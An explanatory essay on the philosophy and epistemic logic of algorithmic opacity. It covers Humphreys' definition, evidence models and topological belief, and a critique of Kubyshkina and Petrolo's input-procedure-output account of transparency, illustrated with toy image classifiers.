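# The logic of opaque algorithms: what an agent can know about a black-box classifier, and when it becomes transparent to her

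## What does it mean for an algorithm to be opaque to someone?

An algorithm is opaque to a person who does not know the parts of it that matter, and transparent to her otherwise. The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced this notion into the philosophy of science in 2004, with computer simulations in mind. It is now applied just as often to machine learning, where engineers can build a program, run it and measure its accuracy without being able to explain its answers. In the past few years, a small number of logicians have used epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies knowledge and belief, to try to state exactly what a person knows about such a program, what she merely believes, and what she would have to find out for it to become transparent to her.

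*A logical approach to algorithmic opacity* (Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs by whether they show a dog. A user gives it a photograph of a cat, and the program checks the shape of the head, the shape of the nose and the length of the whiskers. This cat's head passes for a dog's, but its nose and whiskers do not. If the program returns "dog", the user can see that the answer is wrong, but not where the program went wrong. She may not know that head shape counts, or she may know the three features but not how the program combines them, or she may never have seen the photographs it learned from. She would have the same gaps in her knowledge if the program had correctly returned "not dog".

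### Humphreys' definition

Most of the literature starts from Humphreys's definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), on which a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a given moment if and only if X does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. One unknown element is enough, so a process is as opaque to someone who knows nine of its ten relevant elements as it is to someone who knows none. Humphreys saw this and left it to readers to define "partially" and "fully" opaque. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which scientists can sometimes lower by changing how they build and run a simulation.

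Humphreys added a stronger notion. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's own nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. Most computer simulations, on this view, are essentially opaque to human beings, because no person or group can in practice reproduce computations so fast and so complex. (Speed is probably a red herring. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet a programmer can read the code and the logs afterwards. Size and complexity are what defeat her.)

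"Impossible" can be read more or less strongly. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes it to reflect practical limits on time, money and computing power, so that better analytic tools can reduce what an agent cannot know. San Pedro takes the agent's nature to stay fixed while her state of knowledge changes. Humphreys' own remarks lean towards the practical reading, since he allowed that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now need a simulation. One could reply that the scientists would then have replaced one process with another, and that the original simulation would remain just as opaque.

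Humphreys' definition makes opacity relative to an agent, and ordinary opacity relative to a time as well. A process that is opaque to someone on Monday can be transparent to her by Friday if she spends the week studying it, and it can already be transparent to her colleague on Monday. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, a 2026 paper on astrophysics, treats "perspectival" opacity, which arises only for some users, as one kind among others, but on Humphreys' definition all opacity is perspectival.

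People easily forget that opacity is relative to an agent. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) wrote that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a language model's output in real time. One reader objected that he did not know how his refrigerator worked either, and Schliesser answered that opacity is relative to the responsible agent. Another reader thought the layman's ignorance irrelevant, since experts can work out why a refrigerator failed. By Humphreys' definition, the refrigerator is opaque to the layman and may well be transparent to the expert. The readers were disagreeing about whose ignorance should worry anyone, which is a separate question. Creel, for instance, deliberately considers only the opacity that troubles skilled and knowledgeable people.

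In computer security, opacity is desirable. A system is opaque when an intruder who watches it can never be certain of its secret. *On Epistemic Properties in Discrete-Event Systems* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) starts from this sense of the word.

### What the definition leaves open

Humphreys did not explain what it is to *know* an element of a process. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, lists some candidates: knowing that the element exists, what it does in the computation, what its inputs and outputs are, or that its result is correct. The user of the dog classifier might know that the program measures noses but not whether it measures them well, and the definition doesn't settle whether that counts as knowing the element.

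Humphreys also did not specify which elements are relevant, except to say in a footnote that this depends on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, for example, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to keep. Beisbart argues that this omission leads to a dilemma. If we divide a simulation into large pieces, such as "solve the equations for this moment", each piece plainly matters, but a scientist can know the results of them all. If we divide it into single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Either way, the simulation no longer counts as opaque. The same argument can be applied to a neural network, with layers as the large pieces and multiplications as the small ones.

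Zednik counts an element of a system as relevant if the agent can cite it to explain the system's output or another of its elements, and he thinks which elements are relevant depends on her role. For a program that assesses loan applicants, a bank teller needs to know what sort of value goes into each field and which output to pass on, while an engineer needs to know the parameters or internal representations that lead from the inputs to the output. Beisbart objects to tying relevance to an agent's projects, because a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who didn't care about it. Using roles partly answers this objection, since a teller who doesn't care about the process still has the same role.

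Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), tie relevance to justification instead. On their account, a process is opaque to an agent who cannot access and survey every step of the justification for its result. (Their larger aim is to show that we can be justified in trusting a reliable process even if it stays opaque.) Beisbart grants that this definition avoids the dilemma, since nobody can check a whole large simulation by hand, however it is divided. But he finds it too narrow, because someone could check every step and still not understand why the result came out as it did, and he counts that as opacity too.

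### Three kinds of transparency, and a question about models

Creel deals with this vagueness by distinguishing three kinds of transparency. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, that is, the high-level rules that lead from input to output. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of one particular run, including the hardware and data it used.

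Each kind of transparency can fail in its own way. Programmers of climate models add patches that make the model work but have no theoretical reason behind them. After enough patches, the tidy description of the algorithm may no longer be true of the program, in which case functional transparency is lost. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not known about. They knew what the code was meant to compute but were wrong about how it did so. A particular run can also go wrong when cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, which no amount of studying the algorithm or the source code would reveal.

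Creel holds that an agent can have any one of the three kinds of transparency without the others. Suppose the dog classifier is a small neural network and its user has all the weights. She can trace how every neuron responds to a new photograph and predict the label. She still cannot say why the network sorts photographs as it does, or how much each neuron contributed, so she lacks functional transparency. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) instead argues that trained networks are opaque at the level of the algorithm and "thus" at the structural level as well. The inference is appealing because it is hard to see how anyone could know how code realises an algorithm without knowing the algorithm. Creel would answer that tracing the neurons does give some knowledge, though limited, of how the code works.

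Machine learning also involves two algorithms, the one that does the training and the one that training produces, and one may be more opaque to an agent than the other. Students in a first course write training procedures themselves, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* treats these procedures as unmysterious. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), however, uses the term "learning opacity" to describe how designers with full access to the learning process may still not understand how the network learns. The two positions are compatible, because someone can know every rule of a procedure without understanding why following the rules produces the result it does.

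The opacity discussed so far is opacity of computation, where the operations are too many or too entangled to follow. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, distinguishes this from opacity of models, which concerns how a model relates to whatever it is a model of. An agent may follow the operations perfectly well and still not know what they stand for. Greif compares the elements of an ordinary scientific model to brush strokes, each of which may depict something, and the elements of a computer model to letters of the alphabet, which mean nothing on their own. In the dog classifier, "shape of the nose" is a convenient fiction, since a real network computes quantities that may match no feature anyone has a word for. Humphreys later wrote of the "representational opacity" of such systems, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*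 (2026) discusses at length.

### Classifiers, worlds and knowledge

In *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems*, Liu and Lorini (2022) treat a classifier as a function that takes an instance, described by the features it has and lacks, and returns one label. This leaves out code, hardware and training history, so of Creel's three kinds of transparency, only functional transparency has an obvious counterpart in their logic.

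The account of knowledge used here relies on an idea that goes back to the logician Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work. A *possible world* is one complete way things might be. An agent's information rules out some worlds, and she *knows* a statement if it is true in every world that remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. When Zoe hears the hen, she is left with two worlds, one with a dog in the yard and one without. Both contain a hen, so she knows there is a hen, but she does not know whether there is a dog.

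The user of the dog classifier can be in the same position. Suppose, ignoring whiskers, that she has narrowed the program down to two rules. In world 1, it labels a photograph "dog" if the head looks like a dog's. In world 2, it also requires a dog-like nose.

| Photograph | World 1 (head alone) | World 2 (head and nose) |
|---|---|---|
| dog-like head, dog-like nose | dog | dog |
| dog-like head, other nose (the cat) | dog | not dog |
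| other head, dog-like nose | not dog | not dog |
| other head, other nose | not dog | not dog |

She knows the label of every photograph except the cat's, since the two worlds agree on the other three rows. She can therefore predict most of what the classifier will do, but it remains opaque to her because she does not know the rule. Suppose world 1 is actual. When she submits the cat, the program mistakenly returns "dog", which eliminates world 2, so she now knows the rule. The programmer, who wrote the rule, could exclude world 2 from the start. Humphreys' relativity of opacity to agent and time is represented here by which worlds each agent's knowledge leaves open at a given time.

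Logicians write *K*φ for "the agent knows that φ" and *B*φ for "the agent believes that φ". Belief works like knowledge, but over a different set of worlds, those that fit what she believes. Before the test she may have been sure that nobody would write a dog detector that ignores noses. In that case, only world 2 fitted her beliefs, and she wrongly believed that the classifier would label the cat "not dog". By contrast, if *K*φ holds, φ must be true, because the actual world is always among those she cannot rule out.

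This picture measures only an agent's information. Someone who knows every weight of a large network can rule out every function but one, so by the simple definition of knowledge she knows all the network's labels, however little she could ever work out from the weights. Humphreys had such a person in mind when he wrote of essential opacity, but the definition does not count the network as opaque to her.

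### What a formal treatment can add

On Humphreys' definition, a process is opaque to an agent when she fails to know at least one of its relevant elements. If *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ state those elements, the condition is ¬*K*e₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬*K*eₙ. Using this formula requires a list of the elements and a rule for *K*, both of which Humphreys left open. Logic does not supply the list, so Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, had to bring in their own, on which an agent needs justification for an algorithm's input, procedure and output.

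Because Kubyshkina and Petrolo state their conditions explicitly, we can test whether any two of them guarantee the third. They construct three models of four worlds each, and in each the agent satisfies two of the conditions and fails the other. One such model is enough to refute a claim that two conditions guarantee a third, and it is small enough to check by hand.

Formal work also reveals consequences that are easy to miss in prose. Suppose the user wants to know why her photograph got its label, and will accept as an explanation a minimal set of its features that guarantees the label. If she knows the classifier's function, such a set always exists, because the full list of features guarantees the label and she can remove features until removing any more would break the guarantee. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) notes that such a set may not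 exist for a black box, understood as uncertainty among several functions. In the table, while both worlds are open, even the complete description of the cat, dog-like head and other nose, leads to "dog" in one world and "not dog" in the other. No list of the photograph's features can then explain the label to her until she learns more about the classifier.

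## How can logic represent what an agent's evidence supports?

A set of possible worlds can represent what an agent knows or believes, but it leaves out her reasons. Two users of the dog classifier may both be sure that it checks noses, one because she read the manual and the other because a colleague mentioned it. The same set of worlds represents both users' beliefs. Anyone who defines opacity as a lack of justification, as Kubyshkina and Petrolo do, therefore has to represent the evidence too.

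Logicians can represent what an agent's evidence supports using *evidence models*, which van Benthem and Pacuit (2011) introduced in *Dynamic Logics of Evidence-Based Belief*. These models treat a piece of evidence as the set of worlds in which it is true. This gives more detail than a single set of worlds for everything the agent believes, but less than a transcript of all she has read and heard.

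### Worlds, evidence sets and scenarios

An evidence model consists of a non-empty set *W* of possible worlds that the agent cannot rule out, a specification of which basic facts hold in each world, and a collection of *evidence sets*, each of which is a set of worlds. In general, the collection can differ from world to world. The simpler *uniform* models have the same collection in every world, so the agent is never wrong about what evidence she has. All the examples below are uniform.

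The collection of evidence sets must exclude the empty set, because evidence that is true in no world would contradict itself. It must also include *W*, so the agent always has at least the trivial evidence that the actual world is one she considers possible.

There are no other restrictions on evidence sets. An evidence set may leave out the actual world, as when the manual is out of date, and two evidence sets may have no world in common, as when the manual and the colleague contradict each other. People do talk of fake or misleading evidence, though epistemologists often reserve the word "evidence" for what is true. An agent usually can't tell which of her sources are reliable, but she still has to form her beliefs from what they give her.

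Since she cannot always put all her evidence together, van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit, in *Evidence Logic*, let her put together as much as she can. A *scenario* is a largest collection of evidence sets of which any finitely many share a world. "Largest" means that adding any other evidence set would destroy this property. The worlds that belong to every set in a scenario are the ones it leaves open. The three operators then work as follows:

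- *K*φ is true if φ holds at every world in *W*.
- □φ is true if φ holds throughout at least one evidence set.
- *B*φ is true if, for every scenario, φ holds at every world the scenario leaves open.

Van Benthem and his co-authors write *A* for *K*, and suggest knowledge as its natural reading. Evidence never removes worlds from *W*. A user who reads in the manual that the program checks noses has evidence that it does, but she still considers worlds where the manual is wrong possible, so she doesn't know that the program checks noses.

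### Two small models

Suppose the user has narrowed the dog classifier down to four rules. She reads in the manual that it checks heads, and a colleague tells her that it checks noses. Let *r* be the statement that it checks both.

| World | What the program checks | In the manual's set? | In the colleague's set? | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | head alone | yes | no | false |
| 2 | head and nose | yes | yes | true |
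| 3 | nose alone | no | yes | false |
| 4 | whiskers alone | no | no | false |

Her evidence sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and the whole space {1, 2, 3, 4}. All three contain world 2, so together they form the only scenario, and world 2 is the only world it leaves open. Since *r* is true there, she believes *r*. But *r* does not hold throughout any of the three sets, so she has no single piece of evidence for it. She reached this belief by combining two sources, neither of which told her that the program checks both. If world 1 is actual, the colleague was wrong and her belief in *r* is false.

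The second model has only worlds 1, 2 and 3, and the colleague now insists that the program checks only the nose. The evidence sets are {1, 2}, {3} and {1, 2, 3}. Let *p* be the statement that the program checks heads, which is true at worlds 1 and 2. The agent has evidence for *p* from the manual and evidence for not-*p* from the colleague. These two sets share no world, so there are two scenarios. One combines the manual's set with the whole space and leaves worlds 1 and 2 open. The other combines the colleague's set with the whole space and leaves world 3 open. To believe either statement, she would need it to hold at all three worlds. She believes neither, because *p* fails at world 3 and not-*p* fails at worlds 1 and 2.

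Ten manuals agreeing against the one colleague would make no difference, because ten reports with the same content are one evidence set. The models also contain no measure of how reliable a source is, although van Benthem and Pacuit think one could be added. In a finite model, one piece of evidence for φ is always enough to stop the agent believing not-φ, because some scenario includes that evidence set, and every world the scenario leaves open lies inside the set, where φ holds.

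This would be a silly way to treat everything an agent has ever heard, because a single crank could talk her out of any belief. The models are more plausible if evidence sets represent only what she *accepts* as evidence, as van Benthem and Pacuit put it, but then they leave out much of what being reasonable involves, which is deciding what to accept.

### How the three operators are related

If the agent knows φ, she has evidence for it, because φ holds throughout *W* and *W* is an evidence set. She also believes it, because every world that a scenario leaves open belongs to *W*. Van Benthem and Pacuit note that no other implications hold among knowledge, evidence and belief. The first model has belief without evidence, the second has evidence without belief, and neither evidence nor belief implies knowledge.

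If the user has evidence for φ, she has evidence for anything that follows from φ, because it holds throughout the same evidence set. But she can have evidence for two claims without having evidence for their conjunction. In the first model she has evidence that the program checks heads and evidence that it checks noses, but none that it checks both. In the second she has evidence for *p* and for not-*p*, and she could have evidence for their conjunction only if she had an empty evidence set. If she *knows* one of the claims, however, evidence for the other is enough. □φ and *K*ψ together imply □(φ ∧ ψ), since ψ holds everywhere.

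An agent who knows two propositions also knows their conjunction. The same holds for belief, though one can doubt that it should. Shi, Smets and Velázquez-Quesada (2017), in *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures*, describe Tom, whose local zoo has a new animal that is either a penguin, a pterosaur or a bat. Two colleagues he trusts tell him that it can fly and that it is not a mammal. On these two reports alone, the evidence sets overlap as they did in the first model, so Tom ends up believing that the zoo has a pterosaur.

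Tom could count his conviction that pterosaurs are extinct as a third piece of evidence. Any two pieces of evidence then have an animal in common, but no animal fits all three, so there are three scenarios, each leaving a different animal open. Tom no longer believes that the animal is a pterosaur, but he also no longer believes that it can fly. Shi and her co-authors want him to keep believing that the animal can fly and that it is not a mammal, without believing that it is a pterosaur. In their version, other colleagues have also named each of the three animals, and some pieces of evidence can defeat others without being defeated in return. Tom then holds both beliefs but does not believe their conjunction, and they argue that this need not make him irrational.

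Belief also cannot be defined in terms of the other two operators. Suppose two colleagues each tell a user that the program checks either the head or the nose, but not both. One adds that if it checks the nose, it checks its length; the other adds that if it checks the nose, it checks its colour. Their two evidence sets share only the world where the program checks the head, so the user believes that it does. A second user has heard only "the head or the nose". If we consider only statements about heads and noses, both users have evidence for the same statements and know the same ones, but the second has no belief about which the program checks. Van Benthem and Pacuit prove the result with a similar pair of models.

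### Inconsistent belief in infinite models

Van Benthem and Pacuit restricted themselves to finite models. In an infinite model, an agent can believe a contradiction even though no two pieces of her evidence conflict.

Suppose the agent knows that a program will eventually stop, and let world *n* be the one where it stops at step *n*. For every number *n*, some source tells her that the program will not stop before step *n*, so her evidence sets are {0, 1, 2, …}, {1, 2, 3, …}, {2, 3, 4, …} and so on. Any finite number of these sets have a world in common, because the one that starts latest is contained in the others. The whole collection is therefore a scenario, and the only one. But no number belongs to every set, so this scenario leaves no world open. Believing φ requires φ to hold at every world left open, which is trivially true when there are none. She therefore believes every proposition,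 including both that the program will stop at step 5 and that it won't.

Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues (2022), in *Justified belief, knowledge, and the topology of evidence*, say this happens because the agent only has to make finitely many pieces of evidence fit together at a time, while her beliefs depend on what infinitely many have in common. Requiring all the sets in a scenario to share a world would not help in this example. Any collection that met the requirement could still take in a further report, so there would be no scenarios and she would again believe everything.

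Their solution is to define belief using finite collections of evidence instead of the largest ones. An agent believes φ if she can extend every finite, consistent collection of her evidence to another finite, consistent collection that supports φ. She can add the report that the program won't stop before step 1,000 to any such collection, so she believes that it won't. She never believes a contradiction, because the sets in a finite, consistent collection always share a world. Oddly, though, she still believes, for every number n, that the program won't stop before step n, while knowing that it will stop. No possible world makes all her beliefs true, although any finite set of them is consistent.

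The name "topological" comes from an equivalent definition. The non-empty intersections of finitely many evidence sets, together with all unions of these intersections and the empty set, form a *topology*, whose members are called open sets. A non-empty open set inside the set of φ-worlds is an *argument* for φ. If it also overlaps every other non-empty open set, so that none of her evidence contradicts it, it is a *justification* for φ. Baltag and his co-authors prove that she believes φ exactly when she has a justification for it. In the first small model, {2} is the intersection of the manual's set and the colleague's and overlaps every other non-empty open set, so it justifies *r*. In the second, {1, 2} is an argument for *p* but not a justification, because it does not overlap {3}.

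The old and new definitions agree whenever the agent has finitely many evidence sets. This includes the dog classifier, since three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of photograph, and so only 256 ways of labelling them "dog" or "not dog".

With infinite evidence, the two definitions can disagree even where the old one gives consistent beliefs. If we add a world where the program never stops and put it in every evidence set, the agent believes on the old definition that the program will never stop, because this is the only world that all the reports allow. On the new definition she doesn't, because no finite number of reports supports it. If we also add, for each number, a source that says the program stops at exactly that step, she believes on the new definition that the program will stop, but not on the old one. Baltag and his co-authors call inconsistent belief "a bug, not a feature",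 and most people would agree. The new definition removes it, but the agent then cannot draw a conclusion that needs infinitely many premises at once, which is something no real agent can do anyway.

The topology also gives a less demanding notion of knowledge than *K*. In this sense, an agent knows φ if she has a justification for it that contains the actual world. If world 2 of the first model is actual, she knows *r* in this sense, although *K*r is false. If world 4 is actual, she still believes that the program checks either both head and nose or whiskers alone. Her belief is true, but only by luck. She doesn't know it, because her one justification, {2}, does not contain world 4. Philosophers have worried about justified true beliefs of this kind since Edmund Gettier described some in 1963.

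### Which logics are complete?

A logic is *sound and complete* for a class of models if its axioms and rules prove exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every model in the class. *Evidence Logic* contains soundness and completeness proofs for four classes: all evidence models, uniform models, *flat* models (where every scenario leaves at least one world open), and models that are both flat and uniform. The logics of flat models have the extra axiom □φ → ¬*B*¬φ, the principle that let a single crank block a belief.

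Every finite model is flat, so the statement that the agent does not believe a contradiction is true in all finite models but false in the example of the program that stops. Without flatness, then, some invalid formulas are true in every finite model. Van Benthem and colleagues show that in the flat logics, every invalid formula is false in some finite model. They also show that a mechanical procedure can decide which formulas are valid in the flat and in the general logic, but leave open how long it must take. The later *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit, 2018) adds an operator for how plausible the agent finds each world. For models that are both flat and uniform, it proves completeness only for single formulas and leaves open whether completeness extends to reasoning from infinitely many premises.

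Baltag and colleagues show that, under the topological definition, the laws of belief alone are those of KD45, a standard logic of belief. Beliefs are consistent and closed under logical consequence, and the agent is right about what she does and does not believe. Basing belief on evidence therefore adds only laws that connect belief with evidence and knowledge. They also give a complete and decidable logic for a richer language with operators for *true* evidence, in which all the other operators can be defined. *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (2025) applies the same semantics to groups of agents.

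## What must an agent have for an algorithm to count as transparent to her?

Humphreys did not specify which elements of a process are relevant or what it takes to know one. Kubyshkina and Petrolo take the relevant elements to be the input, the procedure and the output. They base this on the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* by Cormen and colleagues, which informally describes an algorithm as a procedure that takes some values as input and produces others as output. They also replace knowledge with justification. An algorithm is opaque to an agent at a given time if and only if she then lacks an epistemic justification for at least one of its input, procedure and output.

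The method comes from *Grounds for trust*, which had already defined opacity in terms of justification. Fixing three components in advance also avoids Beisbart's dilemma about how finely to divide a process, but only because the definition already specifies the division.

### A face-recognition program

Kubyshkina and Petrolo illustrate the definition with a convolutional neural network that recognises faces. The network has several hidden layers between its input and output layers. Some of them perform convolutions, which means they slide a small filter across the image and record how well each patch matches it. Such a network can be opaque to its user in three ways.

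The agent may not know which images the designers trained the network on. This is *input opacity*, which concerns how the photograph she submits relates to the training images. She may not understand the hidden layers, perhaps because she doesn't know what a convolution is. This is *procedure opacity*. Or the network may report that two faces are different when she knows they are the same. This is *output opacity*, a conflict between the output and what she already believes. In principle each can occur without the others, but the researchers think the three are entangled in most real algorithms.

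The first kind is harder to define than it seems. Training images are input to the training algorithm, not to the network it produces, and the formal part of the paper treats the input as the data that someone inserts into the algorithm. On that reading, a sorting routine is opaque to the programmer who wrote it if she doesn't know which lists her customers will sort, even though she understands every line of it. The definition makes more sense if it applies to one run of an algorithm on one input, because then the programmer is only missing a run to examine.

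An odder consequence of output opacity is that a program can be opaque to its programmer even when she understands its mistake. Suppose the programmer of the dog classifier wrote a rule that classifies animals by their heads alone. She submits the photograph of the cat, the program returns "dog", and she sees at once what went wrong. But she doesn't believe that the photograph shows a dog, so she has no justification for the output, and the program is opaque to her. She would avoid this if "the output" meant only the fact that the program returned "dog", which she does believe. But anyone who can read a screen believes that too, so the condition would exclude hardly anybody. The example of the two faces favours the first reading, on which the output is the claim that the photograph shows a dog. So does the logic, where an output is a proposition that is true or false at a world.

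### Three attitudes for three components

To turn the definition into a formula, Kubyshkina and Petrolo use the evidence models of van Benthem and his co-authors, with separate variables for inputs (*a*, *b*, *c*), procedures (α, β, γ) and outputs (*p*, *q*, *r*). Only the outputs are ordinary propositions. An input may be a picture, which is neither true nor false, so *a* holds at a world if the data belong to that world. Likewise, α holds at a world if the procedure belongs to it.

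Each operator then applies to one kind of variable only:

| Component | Condition | Intended reading |
|---|---|---|
| input | *K*a | she is aware of the data |
| procedure | □α | she understands a particular way of getting the output from the input |
| output | *B*p | she believes the output |

A user can know the data even if the data is incorrect. For example, she can know that a training photograph is labelled with a certain name even if the name is wrong. But she cannot know data that the algorithm does not have, because *Ka* requires *a* to hold at the actual world too.

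If *O* means that the algorithm is opaque to the agent, the definition becomes

*O* ↔ ¬*K*a ∨ ¬□α ∨ ¬*B*p

where *a*, α and *p* all belong to the same algorithm. Negating both sides gives the condition for transparency:

¬*O* ↔ *K*a ∧ □α ∧ *B*p

Each of the three conditions is necessary, and together they are sufficient.

Keeping the operators apart limits what the language can express. *K*α is not a formula, so one cannot write that the agent knows which procedure the algorithm uses. One also cannot write that she knows the algorithm is transparent to her, because ¬*O* mixes all three kinds of variable. The restriction does not change the truth conditions, however, so every formula of the new language is a formula of evidence logic with some letters renamed. Kubyshkina and Petrolo leave an axiom system for future work, but the procedure that decides which formulas of evidence logic are valid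 already works for their language.

### Four small models

Kubyshkina and Petrolo give one model of a transparent algorithm and three of opaque ones. All four models contain the worlds *w*, *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃, and *w* is the actual world. In model 1, the agent has only the trivial evidence set, which contains every world. In the other three, she also has the evidence set {*w*, *v*₁, *v*₂}. The two sets form a single scenario, which leaves *w*, *v*₁ and *v*₂ open.

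| Model | *a* holds at | α holds at | *p* holds at | *K*a | □α | *B*p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four | all four | all four | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | *w*, *v*₁, *v*₃ | *w*, *v*₁, *v*₂ | all four | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | all four | *v*₁ | all four | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | all four | *w*, *v*₁, *v*₂ | *w*, *v*₁, *v*₃ | yes | yes | no |

In model 2, the agent cannot rule out *v*₂, where the data are missing, so she does not know the input. In model 3, neither evidence set lies inside {*v*₁}, so she has no evidence for the procedure. In model 4, her evidence leaves open *v*₂, where *p* is false, so she does not believe the output. In each model the other two conditions hold, so no two of the three conditions guarantee the third.

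In model 3, α does not hold at *w*, so the agent lacks evidence for a procedure that the actual world does not contain. Letting α hold at *w* as well fixes this, and she still lacks evidence for α because {*w*, *v*₁, *v*₂} does not lie inside {*w*, *v*₁}. Model 4 shows a mismatch between the formal clause for belief and the paper's explanation of it. The paper explains *B*p as meaning that the truth of *p* is consistent with the agent's evidence after she has weighed all of it. In model 4 it is consistent, because *p* is true at *w* and *v*₁, which her evidence leaves open. She therefore believes the output and the algorithm is transparent to her according to the explanation, but neither is true according to the formal clause.

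The independence of the three conditions is also less surprising than the use of four worlds might suggest. Two worlds, *w* and *v*, are enough to show it. If the agent has only the trivial evidence set, and *a*, α and *p* all hold at *w*, then each condition is satisfied exactly when its variable also holds at *v*. We can choose this separately for each variable, so we can produce any of the eight combinations of satisfied and unsatisfied conditions. The conditions are independent because the three operators apply to unrelated variables. If they applied to the *same* statement, *K* would imply □ and *B*.

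### Procedures that do nothing

A procedure is supposed to lead from an input to an output, but in these models the procedure α is just a symbol that holds at some worlds and not at others. Nothing connects it with the input *a* or the output *p*.

To connect the procedure to the output, let *p* mean, for the moment, that the program *returns* a certain output, and require *p* to hold at every world where both *a* and α hold. This rules out Model 4, where *a* and α hold at *v*₂ but *p* does not. If the agent knows the input, *p* now holds wherever α does, so any evidence for the procedure is also evidence for the output. She can still fail to believe the output, but only if some of her other evidence conflicts with her evidence for the procedure. If the definition required her to *believe* that the program uses α, the output condition would follow from the other two and could be dropped.

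So the independence of the components, which Kubyshkina and Petrolo describe as an important feature of their definition, depends partly on the definition leaving out what a procedure does. In their 2023 revision, Petrolo and colleagues call the components "related, but irreducible one to another", and admit that the earlier framework had left the relation implicit.

The bare symbol also fails to capture their example of procedure opacity. Suppose the face-recognition program comes in a box marked "uses a convolutional network", and the user has never heard of convolutions. The label is true at some of her worlds and false at others, so it gives her an evidence set, and α holds throughout that set. She satisfies □α without understanding any way of getting an output from an input.

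On other accounts, the algorithm would not be transparent to her. *Beyond transparency* (2025) requires uncovering an algorithm's inner mechanisms and then linking them to its output. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) defines a system as transparent to someone to the extent that she is in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes, and the label on the box gives no such explanations. The causal definition allows for degrees, since a person may understand how a system produces some of its outcomes but not others, whereas on the three-part definition an algorithm is either opaque or transparent.

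The definition also does not specify which formula should represent a procedure with several steps. Suppose the network first performs convolutions (α) and then *pooling* (β), which shrinks the result by keeping one value from each small region. A user who learns about the convolutions from one source and the pooling from another has □α and □β but, like the user in the first small model of the last section, may have no single piece of evidence for both. In that case, she satisfies the second condition if it is □α ∧ □β, but not if it is □(α ∧ β).

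### Why these conditions?

The logic does not show that these are the right conditions. The three together are sufficient for transparency by definition, and the four models test whether any condition is redundant, not whether one is missing. For instance, the textbook description of an algorithm does not mention hardware, so an agent can satisfy all three conditions and still lack what Creel calls run transparency.

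The definition also doesn't specify why an agent lacks a justification. Kubyshkina and Petrolo hope to compare it with Jenna Burrell's division of opacity into intentional (a company keeps its code secret), illiterate (the user can't read code) and intrinsic (the program works in a way that people find hard to follow). All three would probably appear in the formula as ¬□α. This is a weak objection to a definition of opacity, but anyone who wants to remove opacity will need to know its cause.

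The choice of operators is harder to defend. Knowledge, evidence and belief all stand for "justification", but they set different standards. Kubyshkina and Petrolo pair them "roughly" with the components but don't argue for the pairing. The strictest standard, knowledge, applies to the input. If a user has the full list of training images but cannot rule out that an engineer replaced one last night, she does not know the input, so the network is opaque to her.

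An agent needs only one piece of evidence for the procedure, even if other evidence contradicts it. This is a weak requirement, given that most people would look for opacity in the procedure. In the second small model of the last section, the manual and the colleague contradict each other, and the user suspends judgement. If α is the procedure of checking heads, she still satisfies □α, because she has read the manual. She also satisfies □¬α. Kubyshkina and Petrolo accept that an agent can have evidence both for and against a procedure, and suggest that the procedure may apply in one context and not in another. That fits a method that works on some photographs and fails on others, but not a case where two people disagree about what one program does.

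Belief is the most natural of the three to use throughout. In a finite model, an agent who believes something has what Baltag and colleagues call a justification for it, which is close to the ordinary sense of the word. Replacing *K*a and □α with *B*a and *B*α would remove the worry about last night's engineer, provided the agent has evidence against a swap, and the user who suspends judgement would no longer pass. It would also settle the question about convolutions and pooling, since someone who believes each of two things believes both together. The change would require relaxing the rule that each operator applies to only one kind of variable. But an agent could still satisfy all three conditions while being wrong about the algorithm.

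### Transparent, and mistaken

Suppose a user submits two photographs to a face-recognition program, and it reports that they show the same person. According to the manual, the program compares bone structure. The manual is out of date, and the program now compares hair. The photographs actually show two people with the same haircut. Let *a* be the pair of photographs, α the procedure of comparing bone structure, and *p* the statement that the photographs show one person. The user has narrowed things down to two worlds:

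| World | What the program compares | Who is in the photographs | *a* | α | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* (actual) | hair | two people | yes | no | no |
| *v* | bone structure | one person | yes | yes | yes |

Her evidence sets are the whole space {*w*, *v*} and the manual's set {*v*}. She knows the input, because *a* holds at both worlds. She has evidence for the procedure, because α holds throughout {*v*}. Her two evidence sets form a single scenario, and *v* is the only world in both. Since *p* is true at *v*, she believes the output. All three conditions hold at *w*, so the program counts as transparent to her, although she is wrong about how it works and about who is in the photographs.

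An algorithm can be transparent in this sense to an agent whose account of it is false, so this kind of transparency is not *factive*. She can't tell from her evidence that the account is false, because nothing in that evidence contradicts the manual.

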